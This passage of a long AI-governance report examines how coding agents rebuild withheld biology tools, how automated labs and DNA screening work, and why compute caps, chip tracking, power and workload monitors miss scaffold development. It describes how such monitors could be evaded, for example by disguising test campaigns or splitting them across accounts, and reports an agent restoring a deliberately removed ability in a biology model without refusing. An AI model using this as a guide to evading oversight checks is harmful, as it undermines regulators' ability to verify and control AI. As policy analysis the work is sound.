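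The compute involved is tiny, since an A10 can perform at most about 5 × 10^18 FLOP in 12 hours, less than a millionth of the European Union's threshold. However, the agents did not have to find or clean the training data, which could be the hardest part for a tool built on private experiments. Three tools are also too few to establish where the limit lies. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding a tool's code is not enough to keep its abilities under control, and they recommend more work on controlling access to data.

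### Is laboratory skill still the main obstacle?

Biosecurity researchers used to distinguish the risk that language models might help novices do what experts can already do from the risk that biology models might help experts do something new. Righetti and colleagues argue that agents blur this distinction because they can use biology models, modify them and build new ones. To illustrate modification, one of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Claude Code to partly restore an ability that the developers of an open biology model had deliberately left out. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

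That experiment is a modest proof of concept. The improvement on new data was not statistically significant, the engineer could draw on published training code, and better public models already existed. But a larger study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), supports the general point. It found that leaving out sensitive data weakened the targeted abilities, but modest further training restored them.

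Righetti and colleagues expect data to remain a strong constraint on new biology models, though they are uncertain how strong. Better coding agents will not provide a harmful ability that depends on measurements nobody has published, but they could considerably speed up the rest of the work if public data is enough.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a language model and a biology tool may together have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. It recommends testing them in combination, including checking whether agents can recreate closed tools from published papers. AISI and SecureBio published such a test three months later.

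None of these results involves making anything dangerous, and there is a serious argument that practical skill is still the main barrier. A design is only a prediction, and someone still has to obtain materials, keep cells alive, avoid contamination and work out why an experiment failed, often from details that no manual includes. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes its benchmark as covering a narrow part of what an attacker would need, and says the results do not establish that AI has lowered the threshold for developing a biological weapon.

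Evidence on whether AI gives novices this skill is mixed. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task, compared with using only the internet. AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with mid-2025 language models completed a series of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the difference could easily be chance, and the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out, and AI seems to help more with the planning.

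### From an agent's design to a robot and back

Automated laboratories could weaken this barrier by doing some of the practical work. An early example is Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight, Kline and Gomes described in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023). They connected GPT-4 to web search, a code interpreter and the manuals of a liquid-handling robot, then asked it to carry out two well-known chemical reactions. The agent looked up the reactions, calculated quantities and wrote the robot's program. It first used a wrong command for the heating device, then found the right one in the manual and corrected the program. The reactions produced the intended compounds. A person still moved the sample plates between machines.

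OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, later ran this process on a much larger scale. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, an automated facility that customers operate remotely. They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells without the living cells. Finding a good recipe takes a lot of trial and error because its many ingredients affect one another.

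GPT-5 proposes a batch of recipes and specifies what goes into each well of a plastic plate. Software checks that the design is complete and that the equipment can carry it out. The laboratory's control system then turns the design into instructions for individual machines. According to R&D World, the robots dispense the liquids, keep the plates at the right temperature and measure how brightly the fluorescent test protein glows in each well. GPT-5 then analyses the measurements, forms a hypothesis and designs the next batch.

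The system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the system lowered the protein's cost by 40% compared with the best earlier result and raised the amount produced per litre by 27%. SynBioBeta gives the cost as $698 per gram before and $422 after. Because these figures compare two recipes, they do not separate GPT-5's contribution from the benefit of being able to run 36,000 experiments.

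People chose the goal, built the connection, set up the laboratory, handled the reagents and improved the procedures during the project. The task suited automation unusually well because every experiment used the same few operations and a machine could score the result within hours. Work with living cells or animals takes longer, varies more and often requires someone to notice a problem that no sensor measures.

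OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that the bottleneck in much of biology is the number of rounds of experiments that scientists can run. If so, a laboratory gives an agent experimental results that extra training or longer reasoning cannot replace. Nobody knew how well the recipes tested in the paper would work before the experiments, so no model's weights contained the answer. The laboratory's contribution depends on machine time, materials and the number of measurements, so FLOP would not measure it.

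A remote laboratory also reduces the practical skill a customer needs, because the operator's staff and machines do the work. But the operator sees the order and can refuse it, an obstacle that an attacker working alone would not face.

### Controls on access to tools

A language model's compute doesn't measure the abilities of the tools it uses, so some proposals place controls on the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out four levels of risk. Access depends on the risk level and on whether users download the whole model or send requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

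| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| Medium | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identified, legitimate users |
| High | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The checks become stricter with the risk. At lower levels, an institutional email address may be enough. At higher levels, the developer might check a government identity document and the user's publications, and for the riskiest downloads also ask for evidence of funding or call a colleague who knows the project. Hosted copies get lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual requests, keep safeguards in place and cut a user off, none of which is possible once someone has downloaded the weights. Carter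 and Butchello warn that such checks can favour researchers at rich, established institutions. One expert they interviewed thought a person, rather than an automated check, should evaluate what users submit.

Coding agents weaken this system in two ways. First, they can rebuild some tools whose weights are withheld. Carter and Butchello suggest that a developer can publish code and data but withhold the weights if retraining needs a prohibitive amount of compute. But an agent can retrain a tool like ProteinMPNN for about $19, so withholding its weights protects little once the data is public. Withholding weights may still protect a complex tool such as RFdiffusion3, or one trained on private measurements.

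The second problem is that an agent can operate a tool for someone who could not use it alone. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, found that safeguards built into the tools did not stop today's agents. Checking the person responsible for the account therefore matters more than trying to make the software recognise an AI. The Frontier Model Forum recommends safeguards in the language model, the scaffold, the tool and the computer systems they run on, so that others remain if one fails. It also recommends monitoring sequences of tool calls, because a single request can look harmless even when the whole project does not.

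### DNA orders and laboratory records

Making a biological design physically usually requires DNA, which most laboratories order from a supplier. Many suppliers compare each order with known sequences of concern and check who the customer is. Carter and Butchello say that if an order resembles a pathogen or toxin sequence, the supplier can ask for institutional documents and a biosafety officer's signature. They propose nothing this strict for software, even at the highest risk level.

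Screening has a major advantage over limits on compute because it examines the order itself, so it applies equally to designs from a large model, a small model with a good scaffold or a person working alone. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to make it mandatory. In spring 2026, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reported the first serious bipartisan legislation in the United States to require screening.

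Screening offers only partial protection. Where it is voluntary, a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't do it. AI tools can also produce sequences that work like a known one but look different, which makes comparison with a database less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum cites tests in which upgraded screening caught some of these redesigned sequences, and it expects that suppliers will need to keep updating their methods. The results from ABC-Bench also suggest that screening can fail.

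Staff at a cloud laboratory can also review unusual requests before the robots start. The laboratory has to be told which materials to use and what its machines should do, so it can keep a record of every order, the account behind it and the results. Investigators could use these records to trace an incident if the laboratory verified its customers and kept the original instructions. Carter and Butchello's framework covers only software, and they say that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

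These records cover only laboratories that serve outside customers. The robot in ABC-Bench is from a fairly inexpensive range that a small laboratory can own. A group with its own robot, a rebuilt design tool and an open-weight language model would not go through an access check for any of the three, so the purchase of DNA and other materials would be the main point where someone else could intervene.

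## Why scaffold development is hard to detect

Writing a scaffold requires no special purchases, unlike making a biological design or training a large model. Training a large model takes thousands of scarce chips, a building to hold them and enough electricity to run them for weeks.

Training the example model from the first section uses 10,000 H100 chips for 28 days. Developing a scaffold for it, with a hundred rounds of revision and a full benchmark test after each, would use about nine H100s over the same period. The developer would not need to own those chips, because an ordinary laptop can run the scaffold's code and send the model calls to a commercial provider. The provider's data centre looks the same from outside whether or not a customer is testing a scaffold.

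### Satellites and power meters

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how a data centre's physical signatures, the traces an observer could detect, fade as the data centre gets smaller. The paper measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Comparison with other buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
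| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container; 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

Satellite images work well only for finding the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. That is a single small study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Aerial photographs are sharper, but they also show only the outside of a building, and a state can close its airspace to aircraft. To hide a site, an operator can also build underground or pump the heat into a lake.

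Power monitoring identifies possible data centres by loads that stay nearly constant day and night. A utility would notice a constant 10 megawatts, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A data centre that draws 100 kilowatts is one of millions of similar customers. If the operator generates electricity on site, the load does not appear in the utility's records.

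Nine H100s would draw about 9 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. If the developer uses a provider instead, the main outside sign is internet traffic. An intelligence agency might notice that an office exchanges data with an AI company, but so do many other offices, and encryption normally hides the content.

### Tracking and inspecting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

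Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They expect further work could trace most of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty that relies heavily on chip tracking. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The nine chips in the example would be legal anywhere under this rule. If the developer rents access to a model instead, a chip registry would list only the provider.

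Inspectors can count a data centre's chips and look for hidden rooms, but at a scaffold developer's office they would find ordinary computers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres or training runs. Only two of them, whistleblower reports and inspections of AI developers, seem likely to reveal a scaffold project. These inspections can include interviews and reviews of code.

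### Checks on how chips are used

After locating the chips, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing. Most proposed methods try to tell training from inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The optimizer update, the step that changes the model's weights, made training easy to recognise. A scaffold test has no such step, so an accurate classifier would label it as inference.

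Other detectors have the same limitation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a data centre's total power draw to work out whether it is mainly used for training or inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from the chips, and its data include 59 training jobs disguised as inference or non-AI work. Both methods are meant to catch disguised training, but scaffold developers have nothing to disguise because their work is inference.

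Restricting the chips' connections would not help either. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking chips closely in groups of, say, 128 and severely limiting the data that can leave each group. Each group could still send and receive text, but not the much larger updates that a distributed training run needs. Agents communicate with the outside world mostly through text, so they could work almost normally.

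The data centre's operator could truthfully declare the work as running an existing model for customers, and inspectors who reran a sample would confirm it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that most hardware controls target training and that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

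### How much compute research needs

Limits on chips might still slow research by making experiments impossible. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on training methods. It lists 36 innovations used to pretrain two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used in the original papers' experiments.

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with at most eight H100s, or with at most the total compute used to train GPT-2. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that GPT-2's training took around 10^21 FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about three days. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind most language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. Nine of the innovations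 used a negligible number of operations, although some of those nine required many chips at once.

These estimates leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the real totals were higher. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of closed companies. However, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. Among new methods that took a significant amount of compute to develop, the amount used has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, and limits on compute could then slow research more.

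Barnett did not study scaffolds, and scaffold work does not always need less compute. With the example model, 10^21 FLOP is enough for 5,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each, or ten passes through SWE-bench Verified. A hundred passes would take ten times the compute figure for half of Barnett's innovations. But a developer can do useful work with far less. Wei and colleagues improved a cyberattack agent using only eight hours on one H100.

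Scaffold work is hard to detect mainly because a developer can run the computation through the same interface as any other customer, testing ideas on the finished model from the start. By contrast, a researcher trying a new training method needs chips that will run their own training code. Scher also notes that many training methods that work on small models fail on large ones, so someone eventually has to run a bigger and more visible experiment.

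Very large test campaigns would leave clearer traces. The automated search from the first section, which fully tests 10,000 designs, would occupy about 900 H100s for four weeks. A developer who owned those chips would need a facility of nearly 1 megawatt and would be far above the draft treaty's limit of 16. Buying the same tests from a provider would cost about $6.5 million at the price Vals AI recorded for Claude Opus 5. The provider would notice a customer that large, but could not tell from the bill alone whether the customer was running a scaffold search or using the model heavily for something else.

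### What large-scale verification leaves out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images and searches for hidden clusters only as supplements, because a determined state could evade them.

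The scheme covers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for multiple months. Running 2,000 H100s for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly five times the compute of the 10,000-design search. Baker and colleagues chose this scope because monitoring smaller activities would intrude on small clusters and even consumer hardware, and because a small violation could fall within the sensors' margin of error. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even in a small deployment.

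The proposed rules can cover a deployed model's inputs and outputs, so they could still apply to a finished scaffold if a company used it to serve enough customers. They would almost never apply to the scaffold's development. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and network devices might eventually support rules on small deployments too, for example by encrypting a model's weights so that only monitored chips can run them. Encryption would not work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

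### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research itself, beyond limits on compute. He does not specify which research a treaty should ban, so the list can also be applied to scaffold development.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Value against scaffold work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations | Low if the team is small |
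| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Code review by AI, resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, tests for unexplained capability gains | Highest, but only for developers known to inspectors |
| Declared chips | 5 | Monitoring of inference content, review of training methods, lists of approved models | Content monitoring could help; training reviews would not |
| Spread of dangerous AI and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research from being built or spreading | Mostly limits future AI-written scaffolds |

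**Covert projects.** Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. But whistleblowing is less likely when fewer people know about a project. If each member independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, a project with 287 members, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4, would have a 94% chance of exposure, while a team of three would have a 3% chance. Rewards and offers of asylum could raise these odds, but one person can build a useful scaffold alone. Investigators with a search warrant could find the code and test records, but they would first need a reason to search.

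A ban might reduce scaffold work even without good detection, because most companies obey the law. Scher informally guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it may not apply to scaffolds, which are much easier to develop in private.

**Declared organisations.** Code review suits scaffolds because a scaffold is code. An AI reviewer could search a company's software for prohibited features and tell inspectors only what it finds, without revealing trade secrets. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the reviewer. Resident auditors could help, as they do at American nuclear power plants. The mechanisms in this group that monitor chip design and chip manufacture are irrelevant to scaffolds.

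Scher also suggests testing AI models for unexplained capability gains. If a treaty has frozen both training compute and research, rising scores suggest that someone has broken the rules. To detect a better scaffold, inspectors would have to test the company's complete system, because the model alone would score the same as before. They would also need a good earlier measurement, because a poor first test, like the one that underrated Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, could make an old ability look new. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate. Inspectors also cannot test a system they do not know about, and states might not be able to trust each other's tests.

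**Declared chips.** Monitoring inference content is the most direct way to detect scaffold work that uses a commercial provider, because the provider's computers process every prompt and reply. A test campaign might stand out because the same tasks recur with slightly different instructions, and a model that writes a scaffold returns the code in its replies. However, companies test ordinary products the same way, and a developer could disguise the work or divide it among several accounts.

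The larger gap is that inference needs few chips. Scher concludes that content monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters. A list of approved models would not close this gap, because it restricts which models a chip can run but not the software that calls them.

**Spread of dangerous AI and knowledge.** One of Scher's examples is a rule that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and caps the model's scores on tests of AI research ability. Such a rule might make new models worse at writing scaffolds, and perhaps at using the command line, which most simple scaffolds depend on. It would not affect capable models that people can already download.

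### Millions of possible developers

Several of these mechanisms assume that inspectors can focus on a small group of people. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands. The draft treaty's notes put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and the world's professional software developers at 47 million. Developing scaffolds requires programming skill but not experience training large models, so the number of possible developers is closer to 47 million.

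In a group that large, even an accurate screening method could flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 10,000 of the 47 million developers are working on prohibited scaffolds, and an automated check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 violators and about 470,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in fifty of those flagged would have broken the rules.

It is also unclear what would count as a violation. The draft treaty restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence, which according to its notes includes improvements to inference algorithms. But it permits and encourages research on specific applications that does not advance general abilities. A company might improve an agent's memory to handle long conversations with customers, and the same change could help with almost any long task, as better memory did on ARC Prize's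 puzzle games. Inspectors who read all the code could still disagree about whether the change was a product feature or prohibited research.

### What political will could change

MIRI's researchers argue that verification is mainly a matter of political will. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, governments could send inspectors into data centres now instead of waiting for secure monitoring chips. Under the draft treaty, operators would have to switch off any AI hardware whose use inspectors could not verify. Scher and colleagues believe their proposal would have been technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it in 2025. Scher is more cautious in a later study and remains uncertain how easily states could verify research restrictions.

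In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. One reason they give is that chips are physical objects, which are easier to control than data or algorithms. A scaffold is harder to control than chips because it is a small amount of code that anyone can copy.

MIRI's argument relies on stopping AI development before existing models become dangerous enough for their use to matter, so it does not require inspectors to find every scaffold developer. Scher and colleagues say that if a model could already cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence.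 Much stronger models have appeared since, so that judgement is less reassuring.

Invasive measures raise serious privacy concerns. Scher's list includes monitoring software on work computers, secure offices without personal devices, and automated reading of what people ask AI models. He warns that governments could misuse them for surveillance and political repression. Applying these measures to several thousand frontier researchers would already be controversial, and covering scaffold development could extend them to millions of programmers. States would also worry about exposing military and commercial secrets to foreign inspectors.

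AI systems that write code make detection even harder because fewer people need to know about a project. Scher notes that AI systems are easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering to refuse and report prohibited work. People could remove that training from a model, but they would then be potential whistleblowers.

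## What a limit on training compute can bound

Most rules for advanced AI depend on the amount of training compute, because a large training run is hard to hide and scaffold work leaves few traces. Current laws set a compute threshold above which a developer takes on duties such as testing and reporting. Some proposed treaties would also set a cap that no developer may exceed. Neither kind of rule directly limits what people build around a finished model.

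### What the current rules count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. The Commission's summary of its guidelines gives a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, that helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, according to a later update to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the providers' duties since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market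 access*.

The EU total includes all computation intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to a recital of the Act that Heim and Koessler quote. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, says that further training by the original provider still belongs to the same model.

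Other companies that modify the model face a different test. The guidelines presume that a company has become the provider of a new model if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A company that cannot estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Freshfields, another law firm. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The post-training stage of Tülu 405B described in the first section used about one 27,000th of the compute needed to reach it.

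California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

The table applies the EU and California rules to the example model from the first section, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

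| Activity | Compute (FLOP) | Added to the model's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 transcripts of agent runs | 6 × 10^20 | Yes |
| Generating those transcripts | 2 × 10^20 | In the EU, as synthetic data |
| Writing a scaffold and testing it on a full benchmark 100 times | 1.1 × 10^22 | No |
| Indexing 10 million documents for retrieval | 10^19 | No |
| Training AlphaFold 2, which the agent calls as a tool | under 10^22 | No |
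| Running one agent task of 100 million tokens | 2 × 10^19 | No |

Testing the scaffold takes about 18 times as much compute as the fine-tuning, but only the fine-tuning counts in both places. Counting the tests as well would raise the model's total by less than 0.1%. The AI Act, which regulates AI systems separately from models, does impose duties for scaffolded products, but those duties depend on how people use the product, not on compute.

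### The most capable system under a cap

Let C be the compute used to train a model, m the training methods, s the scaffold, t the tools and i the inference compute. The capability of the whole system on a given task depends on all five:

capability = F(C, m, s, t, i)

Nobody knows the exact form of F. The argument only needs to assume that more training compute doesn't lower the best result people can achieve, and that some people will use the best methods, scaffolds and tools they can get. Under a cap C\*, the most capable system then reaches

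highest capability = maximum of F(C\*, m, s, t, i) over all obtainable m, s, t and i

The cap prevents a dangerous capability only if this maximum is below the dangerous level. Regulators can know that in advance only if they can bound how much the other four inputs would add at their best obtainable values. That bound can come from technical or economic limits as well as from law. For example, a task may be so hard for a small model that no known scaffold helps, or the necessary inference may cost more than anyone can pay.

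The maximum depends on the best scaffold that anyone has, so ordinary users' results are a poor guide to it. It also tends to rise over time even if C\* stays the same, because people keep publishing new techniques and rarely lose the old ones. A cap can still make systems less capable than they would be without it, but it cannot guarantee a particular level of safety unless regulators can estimate how much the other inputs add.

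### Working out a safety margin

If regulators can estimate the gain from the other inputs, they can lower the cap to allow for it. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous in models trained with 10^26 FLOP and used without a scaffold, and the best scaffold is worth a 16-fold increase in training compute. A scaffolded model would then become dangerous at

10^26 / 16 ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The cap would have to be below that, which would rule out the example model and every model above the EU's threshold. If the gain were 5 to 30, the range Epoch AI gave as typical for older techniques, the cap would be between 2 × 10^25 and about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

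Better training methods would lower the cap further each year. If they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a per year, and the scaffold's gain G grows by a factor of b per year, the cap after y years is

cap = 10^26 / (G × a^y × b^y)

The table starts from a gain of 16 and uses invented but moderate rates, with a at 3 and b at 2.

| Year | Cap if only training methods improve | Cap if scaffolds improve too |
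|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^22 |

By the third year, the cap in the last column is below the 10^23 FLOP at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A lower cap also does not restrict models that people already have. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, whose training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than six times the cap in year 0.

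The multiplier is the hardest number to get right. It has to be the largest gain on the dangerous task, including gains from tools and inference compute, and this may be far from the typical gain on other benchmarks. Testers would also have to measure it on models near the cap, because weak models sometimes gain more from a scaffold than strong ones and sometimes cannot use it at all. On LawBench, the rewritten scaffold's gain was over 400 with one attempt, which would put the cap at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and about 2.6 with 64 attempts, which would put it at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Regulators who chose the higher cap could set it more than 100 times too high.

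### When no margin is large enough

If a tool does something that no amount of training can replace, such as measuring how a new protein behaves, the multiplier is infinite, and dividing 10^26 by it gives a cap of zero.

A cap on training compute could still work if it kept models too weak to operate the tool. But small open models can already run commands, search documents and write short programs, so such a cap would have to prohibit most useful language models. People who have the tool could also operate it themselves. If the danger comes from a protein design program, controlling access to that program is more direct than limiting the language model that calls it.

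A cap also achieves little when the scaffold contains the solution. In the Salesforce study of scaffolds written by strong models, one scaffold answered every question with ordinary code and never called the weaker model, so the weaker model's training compute had no effect on the score. A cap on the strong model's training compute might have prevented that scaffold, but once the code exists, it works with a model of any size.

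In other cases, the multiplier may be finite but too uncertain to use. SaferAI's estimates of combined gains ranged from about 1,200 to 2.4 million, depending on one guessed parameter. The corresponding caps range from 8 × 10^22 down to 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the lower figure is about what the original transformer experiments used in 2017. A regulator would have no good reason to choose any particular cap within that range.

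### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

Even without scaffolds, better training methods have already weakened the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Many used considerably less. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, even without slowing its own research.

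The statement covers most but not all Claude models. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it. A limit on single training runs does not restrict most of that research.

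According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone can miss capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

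A tenfold reduction would bring more Claude models within the rules, but if better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, as in the table above, they would cancel the reduction in about two years.

### Limiting pretraining loss

One alternative is to limit the result of pretraining instead of the compute that went into it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the tester takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then averages over the whole text:

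loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this measure as a shared standard and reported the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities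 once loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70.

OpenAI was already close to that range. Its strongest internal model in November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, according to 机器之心. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. At that rate, the loss would fall to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

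Unlike a compute cap, a loss limit stays equally strict when pretraining becomes more efficient. If a developer finds a way to pretrain equally good models with a tenth of the compute, a compute cap becomes ten times less strict. In the formula above, a loss limit restricts both C and the part of m that concerns pretraining.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. The table uses data from Kaplan's post, as reported by 机器之心. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

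| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost identical losses, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets OpenAI's curve as evidence that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models.

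These gaps are not evidence about scaffolds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. The compute used for that training counts towards the EU and California totals. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from letting the models reason for longer. A limit on loss would also miss scaffolds, because testers measure loss on the raw model.

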